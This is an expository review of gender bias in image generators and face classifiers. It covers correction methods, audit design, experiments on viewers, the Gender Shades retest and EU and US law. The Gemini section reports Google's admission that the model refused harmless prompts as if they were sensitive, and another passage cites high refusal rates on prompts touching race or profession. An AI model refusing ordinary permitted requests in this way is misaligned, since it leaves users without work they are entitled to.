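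| Correction | Stereotype score, 0 to 5 | Pictures that still matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.39 | 87.5% |
| Rewriting, without naming the stereotype | 3.01 | 76.4% |
| Rewriting, with the stereotype named | 2.60 | 80.4% |
| Steering between two traits, such as "man" and "woman" | 2.18 | 71.0% |
| Steering between two invented scenes | 1.01 | 23.2% |

The last method had the best stereotype score, but fewer than a quarter of its pictures still showed what the user had asked for. The more useful methods depended on someone telling the system which stereotype to avoid. Even their benefit is uncertain, because when a different language model rescored a sample of 297 prompts, none of these methods significantly improved a combined measure of less stereotyping and faithfulness to the prompt.

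Rewriting prompts also fails if the model doesn't follow the new wording. Qwen-Image followed 97% of explicit requests for the stereotypical gender but only 54% of requests for the opposite one, in cases where all three of its pictures for a neutral prompt had shown the stereotype. It drew a man every time it was given the prompt "a woman mover helping with relocation". If a product rewrote half of all requests for a male-stereotyped job to ask for a woman and half to ask for a man, only about 27% of the pictures would show women at a 54% success rate.

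The rewriter's wording makes a large difference. In the test by Park and colleagues, a rewriter turned "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't describe anyone in particular, and the skew hardly changed. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* reports better results with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which was biased towards men for nine job prompts and towards women for five. After Claude rewrote the prompts, all of them produced at least some images of the less common gender. One prompt produced none when ChatGPT did the rewriting, compared with two for Mistral and seven for Llama. ChatGPT and Claude often did better because they described specific, visible features instead of just adding the word "diverse".

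A standard request for diversity can replace one skew with another. Raza and colleagues added one to prompts for chief executives, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. The table shows their results averaged over the five occupations.

| Model | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity request | Distance from 50%, plain prompt | Distance from 50%, diversity request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
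| DALL-E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 points | 30 points |
| Imagen 4.0 | 58% | 84% | 32 points | 38 points |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 points | 30 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 points | 36 points |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 50 points | 48 points |
| All five | 52% | 75% | 37 points | 37 points |

The request raised the overall share of women from about half to three-quarters, but occupations were, on average, just as far from an even split as before. Grok-2's pictures of software engineers and chief executives went from all men to all women, while its pictures of nurses and teachers showed only women both before and after. The figures for individual models are rough because there were so few pictures per occupation.

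Adding the same request for diversity to every prompt can make the model produce a woman every time, probably because it makes each picture separately. No single picture looks wrong, but matching a target ratio requires planning the whole set. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* does this by turning "a doctor" into several prompts that each name a group, in proportions that match the user's target. It also saves the prompts, percentages and sources in a file that an auditor can inspect.

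Park and colleagues' method, FairPro, has the generator's own language model identify likely stereotypes in each prompt and write a new system prompt to avoid them. It lowered the gender skew score from 0.925 to 0.816 on Qwen-Image and from 0.906 to 0.771 on SANA 1.5, so both models remained heavily skewed. Using the same fairness instruction for every prompt made the overall demographic skew slightly worse on both models.

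Automatic prompt rewriting can also hinder users who know what they want. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a study of 1,891 people, some of whom had to reproduce a target image. Rewriting removed 58% of the advantage that DALL-E 3 otherwise had over DALL-E 2 on this task.

### The Gemini episode

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chat app the ability to generate pictures of people, then withdrew it about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over an apparent refusal to draw white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

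Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature, which ran on a model called Imagen 2, to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Because Gemini has users all over the world, Google also wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to return a range of people.

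Raghavan said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in a particular historical setting. A request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should also produce exactly that. He also said the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts as if they were sensitive.

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on. Raghavan would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive pictures. The post doesn't explain whether the tuning changed the model, the prompts or both, so outsiders can't tell which kind of correction failed.

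Google's later models draw people, but their results suggest that both problems are hard to avoid. In January 2026, Balestri got nearly all-white people from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, far from the range Google had wanted in 2024. Dai and colleagues got no picture for 21.2% of their requests to a newer Google model, Nano Banana 2, mostly when prompts touched on race, religion or profession. The rate for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was 0.3%. Dai and colleagues deliberately used prompts that evoked stereotypes, so ordinary users probably meet fewer refusals.

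Auditors should test a correction both on prompts where variety is wanted and on prompts where it would be wrong. Suppose a correction raises the share of women in images of "a surgeon" from 5% to 50%, but the model now draws a woman for 20% of requests for "a man surgeon". Auditors who used only neutral prompts would judge the correction a complete success. They would find the problem if they also used prompts with a correct answer, which either state a gender or describe a historical group, such as the justices of the US Supreme Court in 1950, who were all men.

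Researchers don't always run both tests. When scoring bias, Park and colleagues excluded any trait the prompt specified. They show pictures in which FairPro kept "a male art teacher" male, but their scores don't measure how often it failed to do so.

### What prompt rewriting does to an audit

Popular AI traces OpenAI's practice of adjusting prompts or their results to July 2022, when the company announced a change to how DALL-E 2 handled requests for images of people whose race or gender was unspecified. In December 2023 a researcher extracted instructions for GPT-4 to specify gender and ancestry in image descriptions, with equal probability for each ancestry. The rule was gone by the following month. OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for programmers, still revises image prompts automatically and returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt", according to Popular AI's account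 of the company's current developer documentation.

An auditor who types "a surgeon" into such a product may therefore be testing the model's response to "a woman surgeon". In the example where the rewriter asks for women half the time, the product would draw about 27% women, while the same model without rewriting would draw almost none. Both figures would be correct, but the first matters to people who use the app and the second to developers who want to build something else on the model.

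Prompt rewriting may help explain why audits of DALL-E 3 disagree. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL-E 3 favoured women, unlike the two versions of Stable Diffusion they tested. They noticed during the experiment that OpenAI was changing their prompts and suggest this as a possible cause.

Auditors can investigate whether a skew comes from the prompt rewriter or the image model by saving the revised prompt for every picture. If 60% of the pictures show women and most of the revised prompts ask for a woman, the rewriter is probably responsible. If the revised prompts don't mention gender, the skew more likely comes from the model. This works only where the company reveals the revised text, and the system may still make other hidden changes. With an open model, the auditor can run both the original and the revised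 prompts and compare the results. The auditor should still record the system prompt, because models such as Qwen-Image come with one.

An audit result may also go out of date without warning. Gupta and Brown recommend a separate evaluation of every model version that a company deploys, but a company can change its rules for rewriting prompts without releasing a new version. UK police created a similar problem when they changed the match threshold on their face recognition system without changing the software. An auditor of a commercial generator can record the date and repeat the same prompts at intervals, with enough pictures each time to tell a real change from sampling error.

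## What biased images do to people

When a face recognition system makes a false match or a hiring system unfairly rejects an applicant, the error affects a particular person. But if an image generator draws men in 95 of 100 pictures of surgeons, an auditor usually can't identify anyone who was harmed, so researchers have to show the harm in another way.

Luna and colleagues treat harms as hypotheses to examine in a particular setting, rather than inferring them from a skewed count alone. Only one of the 38 methods in their catalogue measures whether generated pictures change the people who see them.

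### How pictures could cause harm

The most studied effect of biased images is on viewers' beliefs. People who keep seeing images of male surgeons may come to think that nearly all surgeons are men, and may then take a woman surgeon less seriously. Cultivation theory, which researchers developed to explain the effects of television, predicts that people gradually come to see the world as the media portray it.

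Pictures could also affect viewers' own ambitions. A girl who sees no women in pictures of engineers may decide that the job isn't for her. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, cite research suggesting that seeing women in scientific and technical roles can motivate girls to pursue those fields. This effect is plausible, but none of the experiments described below measured viewers' career plans.

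A picture can be demeaning in itself. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) found in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* that Google image results for female construction workers tended to be sexualised caricatures of the job. They called this the "sexy construction worker problem". Girrbach and colleagues cite earlier work that found image generators also produced overly sexualised pictures of women, particularly for prompts about regions in the Global South.

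Users who ask for women may also get worse service, as when Qwen-Image drew men in response to requests for a woman mover. In *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion*, changing only the gender word in a prompt could change which musical instrument the person had. This harm doesn't depend on how images affect viewers, because the user asked for one thing and got another. It is usually small, though, perhaps a few more attempts.

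Finally, Girrbach and colleagues note that developers increasingly use generated pictures as training data. This can make the data more skewed. Suppose women appear in 25% of 1,000 photos of engineers, and a developer adds 1,000 generated pictures, of which 10% show women. Women then appear in 17.5% of the pictures used to train the next generator. The share falls only if the generated pictures show women less often than the originals do.

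Generated pictures could also influence decisions about real people. Luna and colleagues warn that if police used one to depict a suspect, gender bias could lead them to misidentify someone or overlook some suspects. The harm would be much like that of a false match in face recognition, with an identifiable victim.

### Experiments with image search

Before image generators became popular, psychologists and computer scientists used image search to test the effect of biased images on people's beliefs. Kay and colleagues asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, what percentage of the people in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people eight search results for each job, in which they had altered the mix of women and men. Participants picked one picture for an imaginary business presentation and then estimated the percentage again.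 Questions about each job's prestige and education helped disguise the study's purpose.

The second estimate depended mostly on the first. In percentages, the fitted equation is:

second estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × share of women shown

In the experiment by Kay and colleagues, people who first estimated that women made up 30% of an occupation would on average say about 31% after seeing only pictures of men and about 38% after seeing only pictures of women. The paper describes this effect as a shift of about 7%, meaning seven percentage points between all men and all women, with a 95% margin of about ±5 points. Going from 10% women to an even split would move estimates by about three points. Participants gave their second estimate straight after seeing the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted.

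*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared pictures with text in an experiment on 423 people from a nationally representative American sample. One group searched Google for pictures of occupations and another searched for written descriptions of them in the news, with 22 occupations per person. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Participants rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

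The picture group's gender associations were on average 0.06 stronger than those of either other group, whichever gender they leaned towards. The difference was much larger for some jobs, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group. The experiment replicated an earlier one by the same team, which had a nearly identical design but no control group.

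The study by Guilbeault and colleagues is good evidence that looking at pictures of jobs strengthens gender associations for a moment. It is weaker evidence that skew in the pictures causes this, because the study did not compare skewed pictures with balanced ones. A picture of a doctor nearly always shows a gender, while a written description can leave it out, so even balanced pictures might make people think more about gender. The gender in participants' chosen pictures closely matched their ratings, but someone who already thinks of nurses as women may choose a picture of a woman for that reason.

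Two other experiments looked at hiring. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, a preregistered experiment with 459 people found that googling pictures of occupations strengthened age-related gender bias in both beliefs and hiring preferences. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who saw stereotyped search results favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotyped ones. These experiments come closer than a questionnaire about beliefs to testing whether biased images affect who gets a job, although an employer with a real vacancy would have much more information about each candidate.

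### Experiments with generated pictures

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports one of the best-known experiments on viewers of generated pictures. Glickman and Sharot showed people six photos at a time, of a woman and a man from each of three racial groups, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. They then showed Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. White men made up 85% of the generated pictures. The experiment had 100 participants, including a control group that saw abstract patterns instead.

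Among people who saw the generated pictures, White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In the control group, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between these changes was 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. The combined share for the three groups of women fell from 46.3% to 41.6%. Black men and Asian men did not gain, so participants moved towards White men rather than towards men in general.

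The pictures made people's answers less accurate, since only 44.3% of American financial managers are men. Glickman and Sharot replicated the result with a slightly different task, but did not test how long the effect lasts. The participants knew what the pictures were supposed to show and then had to answer a question with no right answer, so some may have taken the pictures as a hint.

In a preregistered experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues showed people six generated pictures of accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors, then asked what percentage of Americans in that job were men. Participants who saw six men gave higher estimates than the 135 people who saw no pictures, and those who saw three women and three men gave lower ones. It made no significant difference whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist.

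Before giving the estimate, participants had to state the apparent gender of the person in each picture, which may have made the study's purpose obvious. AlDahoul and colleagues also count a lower estimate of the share of men as less biased, but whether it is more accurate depends on the job. Kay and colleagues found that people's initial estimates were already quite good, so showing an even split for a job that is 90% male could make their estimates less accurate.

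The largest test, by Sim and colleagues, had the weakest results. Across three studies, 1,881 people tried what they thought was a new image generator. They chose 12 occupations from a list, six stereotypically male and six female, and saw four Stable Diffusion pictures for each. Their stated task was to judge how many looked like real photos, which drew less attention to gender than AlDahoul's questions did.

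Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. In one part, words for men share a key with words such as "genius", and words for women share a key with words such as "friendly". Another part reverses the pairing. Someone who sorts faster in the first part gets a positive score, which researchers interpret as an automatic association between men and brilliance. The table gives the average scores.

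| Pictures for each occupation | Study 1 (833 people) | Study 2 (523 people) | Study 3 (525 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, test only | | 0.18 | |
| None, only pictures of objects | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Four that fit the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
| Three that fit it and one at random | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| Four that reverse the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

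Stereotyped pictures did not raise the score. Sim and colleagues suggest that brief exposure may not be enough to strengthen an association people already have. Pictures that reversed every stereotype, with women as physicists and men as nurses, lowered the score by 0.29 standard deviations in the first study. In the second study, the reduction was significant compared with people who saw no pictures, but not compared with people who saw objects, and in the third study the reduction disappeared.

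Sim and colleagues ran the third study in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration, and suggest that participants may have been tired of news about diversity. Chance is a simpler explanation for its result. The three comparisons against people who saw only objects give a combined reduction of roughly 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.23, so the true effect may be small or zero. An even split, the most common target for correcting a generator, had no detectable effect in either study that tested it.

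### What short experiments can show

The studies seem to conflict because they measured different things. Seeing six pictures can raise someone's estimate of how many accountants are men without changing how quickly they pair "man" with "genius". There is fairly good evidence that pictures shift what people say about a job immediately afterwards, but much weaker evidence that they shift automatic associations.

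Researchers also disagree about how much the implicit association test reveals. Guilbeault and colleagues used a version about science and the arts and found that the picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group. Three days later, only the picture group still scored significantly higher than the control group. But the difference between the picture and text groups was not significant, and the scores were less stable across the team's two studies than people's stated associations. The team therefore calls the implicit results suggestive and relies mainly on the stated associations.

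Sim and colleagues defend the test by saying that its scores correlate with biased behaviour. Even if they do, a small change in someone's score may not change how they treat a colleague. The scores are also noisy. People who saw only objects averaged 0.20 in Sim and colleagues' first study and 0.14 in the third, although both groups had the same experience. That difference is more than half the size of the effect in the first study. Sim and colleagues found no significant effect on people's stated beliefs about gender and brilliance.

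Long exposure to biased images might affect people more than a few minutes in an experiment. Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more frequently also expressed more sexist views, as cultivation theory would predict. But the people who use generators most may have differed from the start. For example, men in the first study expressed more sexist views than women, so the same pattern would appear if men used generators more. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign people to see skewed or balanced pictures over several months and then measure outcomes such as job applications or hiring decisions.

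The effect of generated images also depends on what people would have seen otherwise. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (2026) reports that men made up 69% of the generated pictures, 64% of search results and 73% of American ophthalmologists. Someone who switched from search to the generator would see 5 percentage points more men. By Kay and colleagues' equation, that would change their estimate of the profession's gender split by about a third of a percentage point.

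The change could be larger for other jobs. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2025), two generators drew men in 82% of pictures of specialty doctors, although men make up 47% of those doctors in the English health service. Neither generator drew any female general practitioners. If a viewer would otherwise have seen pictures that matched the workforce, the same equation predicts a shift of about 2.5 points. The equation is based on a single look at eight search results, so it may underestimate the effect of years of exposure, or overestimate it if the change fades within an hour.

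Glickman and Sharot argue that even temporary effects could matter because so many people use these systems. That is true if people see the pictures when they are about to make a decision. But a large audience doesn't make the effect on each viewer stronger or longer-lasting, and a group's share of a generator's images doesn't measure how many people saw them.

### Harm without a measured effect

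Some people would say that demeaning a group, or leaving it out, is wrong even if it doesn't change what viewers believe. Luna and colleagues count degrading pictures as an affront to dignity, which they list separately from effects on later decisions. Kay and colleagues cite a claim from research on television that excluding a group can imply its members are "unimportant, inconsequential, and powerless". On this view, an auditor who finds that a generator sexualises women far more often than men has found a wrong without needing to measure the pictures' effect on viewers.

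A sceptic can reply that an insult needs a target, and the woman in a generated picture doesn't exist. Hardly any user sees the hundred pictures in which an auditor finds a skew, and someone who asks once for a surgeon and gets a man has received a reasonable picture. The sceptic may also worry that no experiment could count against a claim of harm that needs no evidence of an effect.

This reply works poorly against complaints about demeaning pictures. A sexualised picture of a female construction worker is degrading on its own, and real women in that job can reasonably take it as a comment on them. The reply works better against complaints about underrepresentation, because that exists only across many pictures. But the developer can count those pictures and chooses what the generator produces by default. Parents could fairly criticise a school whose textbooks showed only male scientists,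 even if each picture was fine and nobody had measured the pupils' ambitions.

The argument from dignity counts strongly against a generator that never draws a female general practitioner, but an auditor can't use it to decide how much skew is too much, such as whether 40% women is too few. That requires a reference distribution, and the public is divided about which one to use. When Sim and colleagues asked people to choose a policy for generators, 44% preferred pictures that match the real workforce and 32% preferred equal numbers. Only 4% wanted pictures that counter stereotypes, and 1.3% wanted pictures that exaggerate existing gaps.

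### Is image search a closer precedent?

AlDahoul and colleagues introduce their work with the usual precedents, including biased face recognition and Amazon's recruiting tool. Image search is more like an image generator than either of these, because a search for "surgeon", like a prompt, has no correct answer and no applicants. Auditors of both therefore have to label the people in the pictures and choose a reference distribution.

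Researchers first met several of these difficulties in image search. Kay and colleagues started with 96 occupations and kept only 45, partly because their labellers could not agree on the gender of the people shown. Many pictures of firefighters were dark silhouettes, which some labellers frequently marked as male. The paper sets out three options for designers: exaggerate stereotypes, match the real workforce or balance the genders. In *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington news release about the study, Sean Munson accepted that designers might reach different conclusions but wanted them to choose consciously.

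Kay and colleagues found that people rated image search results more highly when the pictures matched the stereotype for the job. A company that tunes its search engine to users' ratings could therefore unintentionally make the skew worse. The same may happen when developers tune image generators with models of human preferences.

The comparison with search has limits. A search engine selects pictures published by others, and Kay and colleagues did not determine whether the skew came from the available pictures or from Google's ranking. A search also returns many pictures at once, so a user who wants a woman can scroll until one appears, while someone who asks a generator for a single picture may never see an alternative. A photo of a woman surgeon is also some evidence that such a person exists, which a generated picture is not. AlDahoul's finding about labels doesn't settle whether viewers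 care about that difference, because it compared images labeled as AI-made with images labeled as an artist's work, not with images labeled as photographs.

Generators can also be much more skewed than search results. Across 685 occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues' figures imply that men were about 57.5% of the people in Google's pictures and 54% of the American workforce, a gap of 3.5 percentage points. The gap for specialty doctors in *Seeing Is Believing?* was ten times as large. Findings about search may therefore understate how much generated pictures affect viewers, although the most stereotyped pictures in Sim's experiment had no measurable effect.

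For prompts that state a gender, and so have a correct answer, Gender Shades is still the better model.

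## What happens after an audit

The best evidence that publishing an audit can change a product comes from a retest of the gender classifiers in *Gender Shades*. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photos of parliamentarians through new versions of the Microsoft, IBM and Face++ classifiers in August 2018. They also tested classifiers from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

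### The 2018 retest

The table gives the share of people whom each product labelled wrongly.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The three companies named in Gender Shades cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the paper had not named, still had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. Amazon's 2018 rate was roughly the same as IBM's and Face++'s a year earlier.

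The auditors followed a practice from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor before telling the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the findings 52 days later, and the published paper named all three. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, just in time for the auditors to present its updated results alongside the study at a conference. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped to name several competitors at once, because none would want to be the one that hadn't fixed the problem.

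The retest doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement. It covers only five companies, and the ones named in the first audit weren't chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Nobody had tested either product on these photos in 2017, so we don't know how much they had improved. If Kairos had mislabelled 42% of darker-skinned women in 2017, for example, it would have improved more than IBM did, even though the first audit hadn't named it.

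Companies could also have tuned their products to the test. The auditors had not shared the photos, but their paper described the collection well enough for a company to rebuild it from parliamentary websites. IBM tested its own product on a replica. A product tuned this way could do much better on African and Nordic politicians without improving as much on other people.

Still, publicity probably had some effect. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Accuracy also improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, although that group had the most room for improvement.

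IBM's own test shows how much a result can depend on which labels the tester counts. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini's retest found 16.97%. IBM counted only the labels that its software gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted whichever label scored higher. Suppose a classifier labels 100 women and gets 17 wrong, but only 75 of the labels have at least 99% confidence, and three of those are wrong. The error rate is 17% by Raji and Buolamwini's method and 4% by IBM's, which leaves out the other 25 women.

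### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the retest the day after its publication. Matt Wood, a manager at AWS, the company's cloud division, called the paper misleading in a post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected that it used gender classification to judge face recognition, which Amazon sells as a separate feature. He also complained that the paper gave no confidence threshold and that it tested an outdated version of Rekognition, from before Amazon improved it in November 2018.

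Wood was right that gender classification and face recognition are different features, and NIST's researchers had a similar complaint about how people cited Gender Shades. But Raji and Buolamwini measured gender classification, and a wrong gender label is an error whether or not the software can also match faces. Wood then blurred that distinction by citing a face recognition test, in which Amazon compared photos of parliamentarians with a million other faces and found no false positives at a 99% threshold. That test did not measure the accuracy of gender labels, and the result leaves out false negatives.

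In Amazon's other, more relevant test, the company ran its latest gender classifier on more than 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy across the groups. Amazon could not have missed a gap of around 30 points with that many photos. Either the new version was far better or Amazon's photos were easier, and outsiders couldn't tell which because the company didn't publish the photos. If the new version was better, Amazon had made much of the improvement before this audit named the company, which weakens the case that naming it was necessary. But Amazon was already under pressure from the American Civil Liberties Union, which had tested its face recognition software.

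In her reply to Amazon, summarised in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini pointed out that customers may keep using old versions, that software can be confident and wrong, and that many users never change the default settings. A sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, gave this some support when it told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later added that officers used the software only for leads.

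Buolamwini also criticised studies that count only the faces a product detects, since failing to detect darker-skinned faces is itself a problem. The 2018 retest likewise left out any face for which a product returned no result, so its error rates may understate how often the products failed.

The debate soon extended beyond error rates to whether police should use face recognition at all. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reported that about 45 researchers had signed a letter asking Amazon to stop selling the software to police. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, asked the US Congress for a moratorium on police use of face recognition. She also urged lawmakers to consider all face analysis, because software that labels age, gender or race can help someone profile people without identifying them.

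### Who stopped offering gender labels

Some companies later withdrew the feature that Gender Shades tested. IBM removed face detection from its public service in 2019, according to VentureBeat's *IBM walked away from facial recognition. What about Amazon and Microsoft*, and left the face recognition market in 2020. Microsoft stopped offering gender labels to new customers in June 2022 and to existing customers a year later.

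Microsoft said in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that predicting sensitive attributes could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate classifier. By 2018 Microsoft's product was wrong about only 1.5% of darker-skinned women in the retest, so error rates alone would have given the company little reason to withdraw it. An audit that only counts errors can lead a company to improve a product that critics think it shouldn't sell at all.

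Amazon still lists gender among the attributes its software can return. AWS's *Gender* warns customers not to use these labels to determine anyone's gender identity, but recommends them for totals, such as the percentage of women among a website's users. At Amazon's 2018 error rate for darker-skinned women, however, a group that was half darker-skinned women and half men would appear to be about 34% women, even if the software labelled every man correctly.

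### Does publicity work on image generators?

After Gender Shades, the companies knew that a better product would make fewer mistakes. Nobody would object to that, and it would raise overall accuracy. A company whose generator shows men in 95% of pictures of surgeons has a harder choice, because its critics disagree about the right target and overcorrecting can cause a scandal, as Google found with Gemini.

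Makers of image models have rarely responded to a specific audit by documenting a fix. When Bloomberg published an audit of Stable Diffusion in 2023, its distributor, Stability AI, replied that all AI models reflect the biases of their training data and that releasing its models openly would help researchers find solutions. IBM, by contrast, responded to its audit with a new version and a new error rate.

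Stable Diffusion also provides the nearest thing to a retest. Gupta and Brown found that the output of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was, on average, about as far from an even split of men and women as that of version 1.5, despite well-publicised audits in between. This doesn't prove that publicity failed, because their labelling software may have miscounted women and Stability AI never promised an even split. But the results show no improvement comparable to the sharp drop in errors after Gender Shades.

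OpenAI publishes "system cards", documents about a model's risks and safeguards. Its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) compares demographic skew in GPT‑4o's images with skew in those of the older DALL-E 3. A comparison like this can show outsiders whether a company's product is changing, but not how much skew the company considers acceptable. The company also chooses the prompts.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) states that the model's core safety measures have the same foundations as those of version 1.5. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* likewise refers back to version 2.0 and describes added safeguards for new risks. Comparing safeguards across versions therefore requires reading several documents.

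Version 2.0 can now produce several images from a single prompt. This could make a gender target easier to meet, because the system could in principle plan a mixed group of surgeons.

Repeating an old audit is also difficult, because companies retire their models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026. Auditors can still run the old prompts on OpenAI's current model, much as Raji and Buolamwini ran the old photos through new classifiers, but they can no longer test DALL-E 3 to find out why three audits of it disagreed.

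A company that gets the results of an image generator audit in advance may learn which prompts the auditor used, and could then write a rule for those prompts and change nothing else. An auditor could guard against this by testing 200 occupations, disclosing 100 and keeping the rest for a retest. If the average distance from an even gender split then fell by 30 points for the disclosed occupations but only three points for the others, the company would mostly have changed how the generator handles the disclosed prompts. NIST protects its face recognition tests in a similar way by keeping its photos private.

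Publicity should work better when the prompt has a correct answer. If Qwen-Image draws a man when asked for a woman mover, people can see the fault without agreeing on how many movers should be women, and the developer could fix it without offending anyone. An auditor could follow Gender Shades closely by naming several companies and reporting how often each company's generator gets the requested gender wrong.

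### What EU law requires

Publicity matters less when there is a law to enforce. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others, which it calls "high-risk". Annex III of the Act lists most of the high-risk uses that matter here.

The list includes systems that identify people remotely by comparing their faces with a database, but not those that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock. It also includes systems that sort people by protected characteristics, such as sex, that are inferred from biometric data. This probably covers most uses of gender classification on real people. An auditor who runs a gender classifier on generated pictures isn't sorting real people, so the rule probably doesn't apply.

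The list also includes recruitment tools. The Act covers software that targets job advertisements as well as software that filters applications, so it applies to an earlier stage of hiring than New York City's Local Law 144 does.

| System | Treatment under the AI Act | Main rule that bears on bias | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions such as searches for missing people | Permitted uses still count as high-risk | Ban since 2 February 2025 |
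| Other remote face recognition, and gender classification of real people | High-risk | Providers must examine their data for bias and, where appropriate, report performance for particular groups | 2 December 2027 |
| Recruitment tools | High-risk | The same | 2 December 2027 |
| General-purpose image models | Separate rules for general-purpose models | Providers must document any methods they used to detect bias in the data, where applicable | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones |

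The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament agreed to postpone them by 16 months for the uses in Annex III, as part of a package of changes known as the digital omnibus.

The rules on reporting performance, once they apply, will come close to requiring separate error rates for different groups. Providers will have to include this information in the instructions they give customers, such as police forces and employers. Job applicants and people in police databases will have no general right to see it, so outside audits will still be useful.

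Large image generators fall under the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidance classifies a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations, unless it can do only a narrow task. The provider must keep technical documentation, which regulators can request, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties.

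None of this sets a gender balance for a neutral prompt or requires a company to test for one, so a provider could comply with the rules for ordinary models and still sell a generator that never draws a female surgeon. Luna and colleagues write that the Act expects providers of general-purpose models to mitigate bias, but this overstates the duty for ordinary models. Only providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", have to assess and reduce such risks, and the Act's introductory text mentions harmful bias and discrimination as one possible source.

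The Act also requires providers to mark generated images so that software can detect them, but marking a picture of an all-male operating theatre doesn't make it less skewed. Older EU law doesn't address this skew either. The 2004 directive on equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services specifically excludes the content of media and advertising.

### What US discrimination law can reach

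In the United States, Title VII allows a job applicant to challenge a practice that looks neutral but excludes many more women than men, unless the employer can justify it. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the company that makes the software can also be held liable under discrimination law.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability, but not sex. In July 2024 the judge allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed it some of their applicant screening. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Claims on behalf of women came later, and the June 2026 ruling that Gao and colleagues describe allowed those to proceed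 too. These rulings let the claims continue but do not establish that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

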